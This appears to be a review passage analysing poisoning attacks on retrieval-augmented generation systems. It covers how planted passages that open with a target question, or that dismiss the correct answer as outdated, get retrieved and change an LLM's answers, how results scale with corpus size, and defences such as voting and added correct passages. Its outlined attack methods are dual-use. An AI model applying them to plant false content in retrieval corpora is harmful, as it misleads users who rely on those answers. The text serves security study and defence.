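The attack succeeded more often where the competition level, the threshold averaged over questions, was lower. On NFCorpus it was about 0.64, and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO it averaged about 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. The retriever searched the same 8.8 million documents for both groups, so corpus size cannot explain the difference between them. That difference of 0.07 is also larger than the 0.057 that the normal model gives for 210-fold off-topic growth, though the 0.057 depends on the assumed spread.

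ArguAna's resistance plausibly has a similar explanation. Its queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, and its documents are arguments of similar length, so a query can have many close neighbours.

A smaller test on the Enron archive, a public collection of a company's emails, shows how sharp the threshold can be. An AI agent searched the archive to answer ten common questions, and for each one the attacker had planted an email that began with that question. The search returned these emails 56% of the time in a task where their similarity averaged 0.70, and every time in another task where they carried different instructions and averaged 0.73.

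Newer encoders gave little protection. Chang and colleagues tested eight on FiQA, a corpus of financial questions and answers. The planted text reached the top five results for every question with seven of the encoders, and for 90% of questions with OpenAI's. A text tuned to one encoder often failed on another, so the attacker needs to know or guess which encoder the system uses. Tuning a text through a commercial service cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per question.

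Other comparisons between corpora are consistent with this, with reservations. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, planted texts in three medical corpora of about 126,000, 301,000 and two million documents, and counted a success when the planted text ranked in the top two. They report similar success rates on all three. For instance, when the planted texts contained personal data and the encoder was trained on biomedical text, the average rate over five sets of questions was 90% on the smallest corpus and 85% on each of the others. Many of the figures for the two larger corpora are identical to two decimals, which is odd for such different collections, so the comparison with the smallest corpus is safer to rely on.

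Xian and colleagues also measured how close the clean documents came to the question. In the smallest corpus, the top five were about 70 degrees away with Contriever, a widely used general encoder (a cosine of about 0.33). With the biomedical encoder, the angle was between 41 and 53 degrees (cosines of roughly 0.60 to 0.75). Even the closest clean documents left a lot of room for another document to score higher.

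In one small preprint, the larger of two corpora was easier to poison. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, planted pairs of documents aimed at computer-security questions and checked whether both appeared in the top ten results. Both appeared in all nine trials among 96,561 Wikipedia articles, but in only four of nine among 67,941 posts from a security forum, where many legitimate posts cover the same topics. On Wikipedia the planted documents also came up for harmless security questions, as one would expect where little else on the subject exists. Nine trials per corpus is very few, but the difference is in the direction that the competition level would predict.

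### Questions that almost nobody has written about

The threshold is lowest where honest text on a subject is missing, which can happen in a corpus of any size. Such a gap is called a data void. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing and the researcher danah boyd developed the idea after watching people manipulate search engines in 2016. According to Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), forum users were discussing how to beat Google by capturing rarely used terms, and conspiracy theorists and supplement sellers were refining the same techniques.

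The open web is the largest corpus that any of these systems search, yet Thomas Germain controlled the answer on one topic with a single page, his hot-dog article. Billions of pages about other things did not protect that answer. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* first attributed his success to how few people search for the topic, since Google's trend data for it was a flat line. Germain repeated the trick with an invented ranking of traffic police by their skill with hula hoops. When his interviewer at Scientific American searched for it during their conversation, Google's AI summary named two of his made-up officers. He expects chatbots to be reliable on a question such as what Plato's big ideas were, because many sources give the same answer. Web search engines weigh more than textual similarity, so the threshold only approximately describes what he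 beat.

A made-up term has even less written about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how researchers published information about a nonexistent disease, which chatbots then presented as real. The case shows how vulnerable such subjects are to false text, but the chatbots may have picked it up in training rather than through retrieval.

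In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. The network was suspected of flooding the web to sway AI systems. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in October 2025, put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% (34 answers) cited a Pravda site.

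All 34 came from narrow prompts. NewsGuard's highly specific prompts accounted for 14, and the other 20 came from prompts that the researchers had matched to details found only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Prompts about three broader claims that major outlets had already debunked produced none. The researchers blame a shortage of credible sources rather than successful manipulation, but the two explanations overlap, since an attacker can pick a question because nobody has answered it. The audit is small, and the researchers saw the chatbots' answers but not the full lists of pages behind them. Still, volume alone does not easily explain the pattern, because the network had the same number of pages online for the broad questions as for the narrow ones.

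## Why one to five passages written for the question are enough

A passage planted in a data void needs only a low score to be retrieved, but clean passages already answer most of the target questions in the published experiments. The composer of the *Mission: Impossible* theme is easy to look up, for example, but a planted passage with the wrong name can still outscore the clean ones because the attacker wrote it for that question.

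### Where the margin comes from

An encyclopedia paragraph about OpenAI might cover its founding, investors and products, and mention the chief executive in one clause. The encoder represents all of this in a single embedding, so the paragraph is only moderately close to the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" A planted passage can be closer because it can cover only who the CEO is, using the question's own words.

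If one encoder embeds both questions and passages, a passage that copies the question has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with it, the highest possible. An exact copy may not score highest when questions and passages have separate encoders, as in Karpukhin and colleagues' system, or when the retriever uses dot products, which can favor a passage whose embedding has a larger norm. But when Zou and colleagues used dot products and planted only copies of the target question, the copies took almost all of the top five places in all three of their corpora.

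A planted passage also tends to have other features that raise its score. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compared their scores over 250 questions per test. Documents scored higher if they were short, put the relevant sentence first, repeated the name from the question or spelled it exactly as the question did. These features often affected the score more than whether the document contained the answer.

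In the hardest test, one text repeated the title of a video game without saying who published it, while the other named the publisher among unrelated sentences. Even the best retrievers ranked the text with the answer higher in fewer than 10% of such pairs. The pairs were artificial, and surrounding the answer with unrelated text is close to a worst case. Still, a short passage that opens with the question benefits from most of these biases at once.

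The basic version of Contriever, which Zou and colleagues used by default, did especially badly on these tests and showed no tendency to rank documents containing the answer higher. But a weak retriever doesn't explain the attack's success. On Natural Questions, planted passages made up 96% of the top five results with basic Contriever, 98% with a version trained on real search queries, and 96% with ANCE, a third retriever.

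The user doesn't have to type the exact question either. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question in five ways. Planted passages' share of the top five results fell from 96% to 83% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 70% on MS-MARCO, and stayed at 100% on HotpotQA. The attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time. For 1,000 unrelated questions, planted passages appeared in the results only 0.3% of the time and changed none of the answers. Their margin over other passages is large for the target question and its rewordings but mostly absent for other questions, so an attacker who wants to change ten unrelated answers has to write passages for each.

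### What the false claim costs

A planted passage must also contain the false answer and enough text to make it believable, and those words pull its embedding away from the question. A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the encoder embeds a joined text as a weighted average of its two parts, each scaled to length one. If the question makes up a share w of the text, and the claim alone would score a, the joined text scores

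s = (w + (1 − w)a) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)a)

A ten-word question joined to a thirty-word claim gives w = ¼. The table compares that with a claim as short as the question.

| Score of the claim alone | With the question as a quarter of the text | With the question as half of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The threshold in the earlier worked example was 0.74, so none of these claims would be retrieved on its own. Two of the three would be retrieved if the question made up a quarter of the text, and all three would be if it made up half. Real encoders don't average so neatly, but a longer story should still leave the question with less weight.

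Qian measured how much one added sentence can lower a passage's rank. For each question, Qian took the clean passage that ranked first and added a sentence containing the false claim, written to match the passage's subject and style. The resulting text reached the top ten for only 38.2% of questions. When Qian first reworked the passage to bring it closer to the question, the rate rose to 84.6%. A stricter limit on how odd the text could look lowered that rate to 76.3%, and a looser limit raised it to 87.9%.

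A passage can also score lower because its answer is false. An encoder starts out as a language model and keeps some of that model's knowledge of facts. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) compared sentences that were identical except for the answer, using eight retrievers and 1,000 facts for each. The facts were chosen so that the underlying model gave the standard answer a higher probability than the alternative. All eight retrievers tended to score the sentence with the standard answer higher, and the gap widened as the model favored that answer more strongly (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52).

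By this logic, a passage that names Sam Altman has an edge over the same passage naming Tim Cook, provided the encoder learned about Altman in training. If the fact has changed since then, the outdated answer has the edge, and it might be the one the attacker wants. The test sentences were short and built from templates, and the correlations don't show how much margin an attacker would lose. The question's own words evidently make up for the loss in most cases.

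### PoisonedRAG's results in full

The usual starting point for measuring the attack is PoisonedRAG, a 2024 study by Zou and colleagues. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers for each of three corpora, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question, and planted five passages per question. Each passage contained a false claim of about 30 words and text meant to get the passage retrieved. The table gives their black-box results when Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. Retrieval F1 here equals the share of the top five retrieved passages that were planted.

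| Corpus | Clean passages | Correct answers before the attack | Retrieval F1 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 0.96 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 1.0 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 0.89 | 91% |

The attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across all eight language models tested. The string-matching rule used to count successes inflated some of these figures slightly. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, it gave 97%, while reading the replies by hand gave 92%. The rule counted one reply as a success even though the reply placed the false answer "in an alternate universe" and then gave the right one.

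In the white-box setting, tuning the passages to the retriever raised retrieval F1 to 1.0 on Natural Questions and 0.94 on MS-MARCO. But the attack's success rate with PaLM 2 did not improve, and on HotpotQA it fell from 99% to 94%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the tuning garbled the text a little, and that starting a passage with a plainly worded question also helps persuade the model.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of corpus size, because the three corpora differ in many other ways. HotpotQA's questions tend to be specific, such as "What 1987 film was Danny DeVito's directorial debut?", while MS-MARCO includes vague searches such as "what is considered early fall?" HotpotQA has nearly twice as many passages as Natural Questions, yet planted passages did better on HotpotQA. MS-MARCO is the largest corpus and had the lowest figures, but it is also the one where many pages are likely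 to answer the same question.

The comparisons with simpler attacks are more informative because they separate the retrieval condition from the generation condition. All figures are for five planted texts per question on Natural Questions.

| Planted text | Retrieval F1 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The target question alone | 1.0 | 3% |
| Meaningless characters tuned to the retriever | 0.99 | 1% |
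| The false claim alone | 0.48 | 69% |
| Meaningless characters tuned to a language model | 0.0 | 2% |
| The question and the false claim | 0.96 | 97% |

A passage that contains only the question is retrieved but doesn't lead the model to the false answer. The false claim alone does lead to that answer, but passages containing only the claim fill fewer than half of the top five places. Putting both in the same passage barely reduces retrieval and raises the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

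The false claim works better without the question on some datasets than on others. On HotpotQA it reached an F1 of 0.99 and 100% success, probably because a claim that answers such a specific question has to repeat most of its names. On MS-MARCO it reached only 0.36 and 57%. The paper's white-box experiments give the claim alone an F1 of 0.93 on Natural Questions, even though the claims were written the same way. The difference between this figure and 0.48 is unexplained, so the exact value of 0.48 is doubtful.

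### How many of the k places the attacker needs

Getting a planted passage into the top-k is only part of the attack, since the model may also read correct passages next to it. Zou and colleagues measured the effect of this mix by fixing how many of the five retrieved passages were planted.

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
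| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One planted passage among four clean ones was enough for about half of the questions. Succeeding on four in five questions required about three planted passages out of the five, and near-certain success required all five. The figures are similar across the three corpora, although the largest has more than three times as many passages as the smallest.

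A simple rule helps to explain these numbers. Let c be the number of retrieved clean passages that state the right answer, and let p be the number of such passages that one planted passage can outweigh. The attacker then needs m planted passages in the top-k, where m is the smallest whole number for which

pm > c

If two clean passages give the right answer and each planted passage counts for no more than a clean one (p = 1), the attacker needs three. One is enough if it can outweigh three clean passages, or if no retrieved clean passage has the answer. Because the number of clean passages with the answer (c) can't exceed the number of passages retrieved (k), a small k also limits how many the attacker needs. The rule is approximate, but it includes every factor that matters at this stage, and corpus size (N) is not one of them.

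In practice, c is low. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrieved five passages from an unpoisoned corpus for each of 50 Natural Questions queries and had a language model judge which were relevant. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages, and only a few had four. Many of the top five passages were therefore irrelevant and would not contradict a false claim.

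Raising k, the number of passages retrieved for each question, makes room for more correct passages. When Zou and colleagues kept the number of planted passages at five but raised k from five to 50, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%, with the corpus unchanged. The planted passages could then make up at most a tenth of what the model read. An attacker can respond by planting more passages, and the success rate rose again when Zou and colleagues did so.

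The model's own knowledge can also make an attack fail. Qian attributes about 18% of failures at the generation stage to well-established facts, such as the speed of light, where the model ignored the planted passage. Some attacks in Zou and colleagues' experiments failed because the planted text mentioned the right answer while supporting the wrong one, and the model gave the right one.

### Getting by with one passage

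Zhang and colleagues argue that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer, and that planting so many takes a lot of resources and makes detection more likely. They limited every attack to one passage per question and tested it on the same three full-size corpora, with k = 5.

Their results only partly support the criticism. The single PoisonedRAG passage still reached the top five for 97% to 100% of questions, so retrieval did not require five passages. With GPT-4o-mini, it changed the answer for 69% of questions on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and for 83% on HotpotQA. With the other GPT models, the rate went as low as 52%. One ordinary false claim therefore works more than half the time, but much less often than five.

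Their own attack, CorruptRAG, is designed to raise p. The attacker is assumed to know the correct answer and plants a passage that dismisses it as out of date. The correct passages retrieved alongside this passage then look like examples of the old error. With GPT-4o-mini, a single planted passage was enough for 92% to 98% of questions, depending on the corpus and the version of the attack.

Zhang and colleagues then tried a defence that raises c. For each target question they added five clean passages stating the right answer, and they increased k to 10.

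| Corpus | PoisonedRAG, before and after | CorruptRAG (first version), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69% → 14% | 97% → 80% |
| HotpotQA | 83% → 1% | 98% → 74% |
| MS-MARCO | 69% → 17% | 92% → 72% |

Covering 100 questions takes 500 new passages, which enlarge the Natural Questions corpus by about 0.02%. The PoisonedRAG passage's success rate fell by 55 percentage points. Part of the drop may come from the larger k, since the experiment raised k and added the passages at the same time. A real operator also would not know which questions to protect. Still, the result shows that a handful of correct passages can greatly reduce the attack's success when they reach the model, though they help much less against a passage written to discredit them.

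In September 2026, Lu and colleagues extended the single-passage attack with ToxicRAG. Its passage is a story in which the accepted answer was once thought right, but new findings overturned it and several institutions now agree on the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions, with Llama-3-8B writing the answers, both ToxicRAG and a one-passage version of PoisonedRAG had at least one planted passage in the top five for every question. ToxicRAG succeeded for 88% of questions, compared with 32% for PoisonedRAG.

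That retrieval figure is weak evidence. With only 115 to 127 clean passages in the index, five passages drawn at random would include a planted one about 95% of the time, and Lu and colleagues counted any planted passage as a hit, even one written for a different question. The gap in success is better evidence. ToxicRAG could hardly have produced the chosen answer 88% of the time unless the right passage was usually retrieved. PoisonedRAG's passages repeat the question, and a planted passage ranked first for 90% of questions in its run, compared with 47% in ToxicRAG's. PoisonedRAG's lower success therefore probably arose at the generation stage.

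The MS-MARCO test used 9,139 clean passages, so chance hits were rare. PoisonedRAG got a planted passage into the top five for 88% of questions but succeeded on only 37%, while ToxicRAG did so for 66% and succeeded on 62%. ToxicRAG's long story is somewhat less similar to the question, as the earlier calculation would suggest, but it almost always works once the model reads it. Each figure comes from a single run, the two methods may have faced different questions, and ToxicRAG's passages could be much longer. Sampling error on 100 questions can't explain the 56-point gap on Natural Questions, but these differences in set-up might explain some of it.

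Three studies have now tried one PoisonedRAG passage per question on some version of Natural Questions.

| Study | Clean passages | Model | PoisonedRAG passage | The study's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,681,468 | GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 97% |
| Qian | 361,000 | Llama-2-7B | 48.2% | 57.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | 115–127 | Llama-3-8B | 32% | 88% |

The PoisonedRAG passage worked best in the largest corpus and worst in one about 20,000 times smaller. The studies differ in their models, their judging and their versions of the attack, so this doesn't show that a large corpus helps the attacker. Those differences evidently affect the success of a single planted passage more than corpus size does.

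### Majority voting over passages

An operator can stop one persuasive passage from outweighing several correct ones by having the model read them separately. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes splitting the retrieved passages into groups, having the model answer from each group alone, and then combining the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt only its own group's answer, however convincing it is. The method combines the answers either by using the keywords that recur most often or by merging the model's predictions word by word.

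The simplest version answers from each passage separately and accepts an answer only if more than half of the k answers agree. Whatever the corpus size N, the attacker then needs more than k/2 planted passages in the top-k, which means at least three at k = 5 and six at k = 10.

Those passages must also be retrieved together, so the lowest-scoring one must meet a higher threshold than a single planted passage would. The last column below uses the clean scores from the earlier worked example.

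| k | Planted passages needed | Clean score the weakest must beat | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | t₃ | 0.80 |
| 10 | 6 | t₅ | 0.74 |
| 20 | 11 | t₁₀ | 0.48 |

When the system retrieves more passages per question (a larger k), the attacker has to write more passages, but each can match the question less closely. If the attacker can easily write many close matches, k only affects how many they need.

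Qian tested this kind of voting with one planted passage per question. The model answered separately from each retrieved passage, and software grouped answers with similar meanings before the vote. Attack success fell from 57.5% without voting to 38.2% at k = 5 and 31.4% at k = 10. Answering five or ten times per question multiplies the response time by about the same factor.

Requiring a strict majority should have stopped all these attacks, since one passage supplies only one vote in five or ten. Qian doesn't explain why so many still succeeded. The most common answer may have won even without a majority. If the four clean passages lead to four different answers or to none, a single planted vote can tie or win. Some of the successes may also not have come from the false claim. When Qian planted the reworked passages without any false claim, the judge still counted 21.3% of the answers as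 successes, and voting cannot remove those.

Requiring a strict majority would also block many correct answers. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, most questions had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five, so the right answer would often fall short of three votes even without an attacker. An operator who wants the system to keep answering such questions has to accept the most common answer instead. The attacker then needs one more passage than the number of clean passages that agree on the right answer, so three planted passages are enough against two correct ones, and one is enough where there are none.

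## Measured attack success as the corpus is enlarged

The corpora compared so far differ in subject and question style as well as size. To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to keep the questions and the attack the same and change only the number of clean passages. Qian ran the largest test of this kind.

### From 100,000 passages to 21 million

Qian planted one passage for each of 3,452 Natural Questions queries and measured the attack's success in seven corpora built from Wikipedia. Contriever retrieved the passages and Llama-2-7B wrote the answers. The fourth column below is calculated and shows what the retrieval rate would have been if it had fallen in proportion to the planted passages' share of the corpus.

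| Clean passages | Planted share | Planted passage in the top ten | If retrieval fell with the share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 23.9% | 57.5% |
| 500,000 | 0.69% | 83.6% | 17.3% | 56.2% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 8.6% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 1.7% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 0.9% | 46.2% |
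| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 0.4% | 41.5% |

As the corpus grew 210-fold, the planted share shrank by the same factor, while retrieval fell by 12.2 percentage points and attack success by 18.3. These drops average about 5 and 8 points for each tenfold growth. If both rates had fallen in proportion to the planted share, each tenfold growth would have cut them by 90%.

The decline isn't perfectly even. Retrieval fell by 5.0 points between 100,000 and a million passages, by 3.6 between one million and ten million, and by another 3.6 when the corpus only doubled to 21 million. The decline may get steeper in very large corpora, but this could also be partly noise, because Qian tested the three largest corpora on a sample of 1,500 questions instead of all 3,452. That leaves an uncertainty of 2 to 2.5 points either way.

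The two slopes give very different estimates for larger collections. At the average slope, the retrieval rate would fall to half its starting value when the corpus reached about 17 trillion passages. At the slope of the last step, it would do so at 12 or 13 billion, a size that a web index could reach. Seven data points are too few to tell which estimate is closer.

If the questions and planted passages were comparable throughout, about one in seven of the planted passages retrieved at a corpus size of 100,000 had too small a margin to still be retrieved at 21 million. Small margins are expected with this attack because Qian limits how odd the planted text may look, which makes it somewhat less similar to the question. A passage that opens with the question might be more likely to stay retrieved as the corpus grows, but this experiment did not include one.

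### Why success falls faster than retrieval

A larger corpus can make the attack less successful even when the planted passage still reaches the model, because more of the clean passages in the prompt may state the right answer. Qian suggests this explanation, and it fits the finding in *Less LLM, More Documents* that retrieved passages contain the right answer more often as a corpus grows. However, Qian did not count the correct passages in the prompt at each corpus size.

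The retrieval rate counts planted passages that reach the top ten, but the model read only the top five. Dividing attack success by that rate, which gives 69% at 100,000 passages and 56% at 21 million, therefore doesn't measure how often a planted passage changes the answer once the model has read it. At 361,000 passages, the only size for which Qian gives both figures, the planted passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions and the top five for 76.8%, so for 7.8% of questions it counted as retrieved although the model never saw it.

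The share of questions for which the planted passage ranks between sixth and tenth probably grows with the corpus, because a passage that slips from fourth place to seventh leaves the prompt but stays in the top ten. At 361,000 passages, the attack's success rate was 75% of the rate at which the planted passage ranked in the top five. If that proportion had held at 21 million, the measured success of 41.5% would imply a top-five rate of about 55%, and the planted passage would rank between sixth and tenth for 19% of questions. That would be a large shift, but the published figures don't exclude it, so some of the extra decline in success may come from retrieval.

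The ratio is also flawed because the judge counted 21.3% of answers as successes even when the planted text contained no false claim. If that rate applied at every corpus size, successes caused by the false claim fell from 38.5% to 20.2% of questions, or by nearly half. Qian measured this baseline only at 361,000 passages, so the correction at other sizes is unknown.

### What the added passages were

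Every corpus larger than 361,000 passages contains the 361,000-passage corpus, which includes about 109,000 passages from Karpukhin and colleagues' data. Some of those passages answer questions, and others are "hard negatives" that look relevant but don't answer them. Qian then added Wikipedia passages sampled across categories, aiming to keep the number of relevant passages per question roughly constant.

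Much of the strongest competition was therefore already present at 361,000 passages, and later growth added mainly background passages. The smallest corpus holds 100,000 passages, fewer than the 109,000 in that part of the core, so the first step up must also have added some close competitors. The whole Wikipedia collection has only slightly more than 21 million passages, so the largest corpus must contain nearly everything the collection has about each question, whatever the sampling aimed for.

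Qian also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. Qian used the retriever's internal gradients to choose words, and started from the clean passage that ranked first for the question. Starting from a random passage on the same topic lowered retrieval by 6.3 points, and from a random passage of any kind by 22.1. The paper's description of the scaling test doesn't make clear whether Qian repeated this procedure for each corpus. If so, the larger corpora would have supplied better starting passages, which would have helped the attack keep succeeding as the corpus grew.

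Qian tested the same planted passages on five retrievers they were not optimised for. The passages reached the top ten for 64.7% of questions on average, compared with 84.6% for Contriever, and attack success averaged 39.3%. Those tests all used the 361,000-passage corpus. Passages that transfer this poorly probably have smaller margins, so the attacker might lose more than 5 points with each tenfold increase in corpus size.

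### Tests on random samples

Lu and colleagues tested their single-passage attack ToxicRAG and the first version of CorruptRAG on five HotpotQA corpora, ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 clean documents. Each corpus contained the documents labelled as relevant to the 100 target questions, plus randomly chosen background documents. ToxicRAG's success rate varied less across these sizes than CorruptRAG's.

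This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because each point comes from one run on 100 questions, without error bars. With the same nominal settings (Llama-3-8B, the default retriever and k = 5), ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions and 80% of HotpotQA questions in the paper's main experiment, but on 71% and 70% in a later comparison of retrievers. At Qian's average slope, a hundredfold growth in the corpus would lower the success rate by about 16 points, which is no larger than the 17-point gap between the two Natural Questions runs.

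Random sampling also makes the competition easier than it would be in a full corpus. If a test corpus keeps a random fraction f of a larger collection, its k-th best background passage is roughly the (k/f)-th best in the full collection. The largest test corpus held 1.9% of HotpotQA's 5,233,329 documents, so its fifth-best background document would rank around 260th in the full collection. The fifth-best in the 1,000-document corpus would rank around 26,000th. The labelled documents raise the threshold somewhat, but most of the close competitors are missing. Lu and colleagues therefore describe the test as measuring sensitivity to controlled corpus size, not performance on the full index.

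Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026) found an effect of corpus size in another field, protein design. In *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, they attacked a system that takes a written request, retrieves 16 records of known proteins, and uses fragments of them to build a new one. As the researchers removed genuine records from a corpus of 712,248, planted records reached the top 16 increasingly often.

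They attribute this to redundancy as well as size, because many genuine records have descriptions that follow the same template. Their main comparison supports this explanation, since it changed the threshold while keeping the same 712,248 records. When requests followed the template, the sixteenth-best genuine record had a cosine similarity of 0.93, and one planted record written for the request reached the top 16 in 58% of cases. When requests used free text, the sixteenth-best genuine record scored 0.83, and the planted record reached the top 16 in 97% of cases.

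### Adding correct answers instead of background

Qian reads the decline with corpus size as a "partial natural defense" and cites the RSB benchmark as broadly consistent evidence. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on CorruptRAG, presented RSB in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They found that attacks worked much less well on "expanded" corpora, but those corpora were hardly larger than the originals.

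For each of 100 target questions, GPT-4o-mini wrote either 5 or 30 passages supporting the correct answer, each beginning with the question itself. The attacker uses the same method to get poisoned passages retrieved. The added passages enlarged the Natural Questions corpus from 2,681,468 passages to 2,681,968 or 2,684,468, an increase of 0.02% or 0.11%. The table shows attack success with k fixed at 5. "CorruptRAG" here is the second version, in which a language model rewrites the fixed template as ordinary prose.

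| Attack and corpus | Original corpus | 5 correct passages added per question | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG, MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG, HotpotQA | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| CorruptRAG, MS-MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

Adding 500 passages lowered PoisonedRAG's attack success on Natural Questions by 51 points. In Qian's experiment, adding almost 21 million passages lowered attack success by 18 points. The attacks and answering models differ, so the ratio between the two effects isn't meaningful, but the number of added passages can't explain such a large difference.

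The added passages displaced planted ones from the top five retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's share of the top five fell from 96% to 48% and then to 19%. The added passages also gave the model more support for the right answer. In the original corpus without an attack, most questions had only one passage with the correct answer in the top five, while the expanded corpora supplied several.

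The earlier CorruptRAG study tested a similar defence, adding five correct passages per question, but it also raised k to 10, so its results couldn't isolate the effect of the added passages. RSB held k at 5, so the added passages alone account for the drop in its results. The smaller k also left less room for planted text. CorruptRAG's first version kept a success rate of 80% on Natural Questions in the earlier test but fell from 89% to 14% in RSB, where its passages took only 7% of the top five places. That version evidently failed mostly because clean passages displaced the planted ones, and both versions did better against the smaller expansion when the researchers raised k.

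RSB's expansions are close to a best case for the defender, since they require knowing which questions the attacker will target and what the right answers are. They show how strongly on-topic growth can protect an answer, but they provide little evidence about a corpus that grows with other material. Zou and colleagues use the similar term "knowledge expansion" for a different defence, which retrieves more passages for each question and leaves the corpus unchanged.

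Pereira and colleagues tested a milder kind of relevant growth by adding a second database containing a copy of the clean documents. If the system ranks both databases together, every clean score appears twice. The threshold at k = 5 then rises from the fifth-highest original score to the third-highest, or from 0.74 to 0.80 in the earlier worked example.

Averaged over their 432 configurations, adding the second database pushed the planted passage down by about 1.7 places and lowered attack success by 4.4 points. Poisoning the second database as well moved the passage back up by 1.6 places and raised success by 6.2 points. In this case the attacker had to plant in proportion to the corpus to restore the old ranking, because the number of competing passages had doubled along with the rest of the corpus.

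### Is a larger corpus a defence?

Qian's results support calling the attacker's cost nearly flat or calling corpus growth a partial defence, depending on the measure. With one planted passage per question, the attacker plants an average of 1.7 passages for each answer changed in a corpus of 100,000 passages and 2.4 in a corpus of 21 million. If success had fallen in proportion to the planted share of the corpus, the second figure would be about 350. Even after subtracting the 21.3% baseline from the success rate at both sizes, the average rises only from 2.6 to 5.0.

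By the same figures, the attack succeeds about 30% less often after the corpus grows, so attack success is not constant. But an operator can get a similar benefit without enlarging the corpus. At 361,000 passages, Qian added a small reranking model that reads the question and each candidate passage together. It cut retrieval by 11.4 points and attack success by 10.7, and added 120 milliseconds per query. An attacker can also raise attack success by as much as growth lowers it by changing the model that writes the false claims. In RSB, PoisonedRAG's success on the unexpanded Natural Questions corpus rose from 62% to 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote them instead of GPT-4o-mini.

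None of these experiments directly measures the poison budget needed to keep success at a fixed level as the corpus grows. Qian varied the corpus in the scaling test but kept the budget at one passage. Sung and colleagues varied the number of planted documents per question in their stress test, while keeping each clean corpus the same size. They measured only retrieval, so their results can't show how many documents it takes to change an answer.

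In the 361,000-passage corpus, Qian found that planting three passages per question instead of one raised retrieval from 84.6% to 94.3% and attack success from 57.5% to 69.2%. If the two extra passages added the same 11.7 points to attack success at ten million passages, it would rise from 46.2% to about 58%, close to what one passage achieved at 361,000. By this rough estimate, the attacker would need three times as many planted passages to offset a 28-fold growth in the corpus. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number of planted passages and the corpus size together, using the same questions and adding to the same corpus at each step.

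## Attacks on many or unknown questions, where corpus size matters

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker knew the target question and wrote passages for it alone, which gave those passages a large margin. An attacker who wants to change many answers with few passages, or who can't predict what users will ask, has to give up some of that margin, and a growing corpus can erase the rest.

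### Each question needs its own budget

A passage written for one question rarely scores well on another, so an attacker who wants to change the answers to M unrelated questions needs about M times as many passages as for one. At five passages each, 1,000 questions need 5,000 passages. This total grows with the number of questions but still barely depends on corpus size.

In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how far an attacker can reduce the number of planted passages needed by making questions share them. They used 500 questions for each of four corpora, with Contriever as the retriever. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top five.

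| Corpus | 100 passages, each opening with one question | 500 passages, each opening with one question | 100 passages shared among all 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19.6% | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| HotpotQA | 41.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| MS-MARCO | 16.2% | 84.0% | 84.4% |
| Wikipedia (47.8 million passages) | 18.6% | 93.2% | 87.6% |

A hundred passages written for a hundred questions cover 20% of the 500 questions, and on three corpora they reached about that share or slightly less. On HotpotQA, some of the passages evidently scored well on other questions too.

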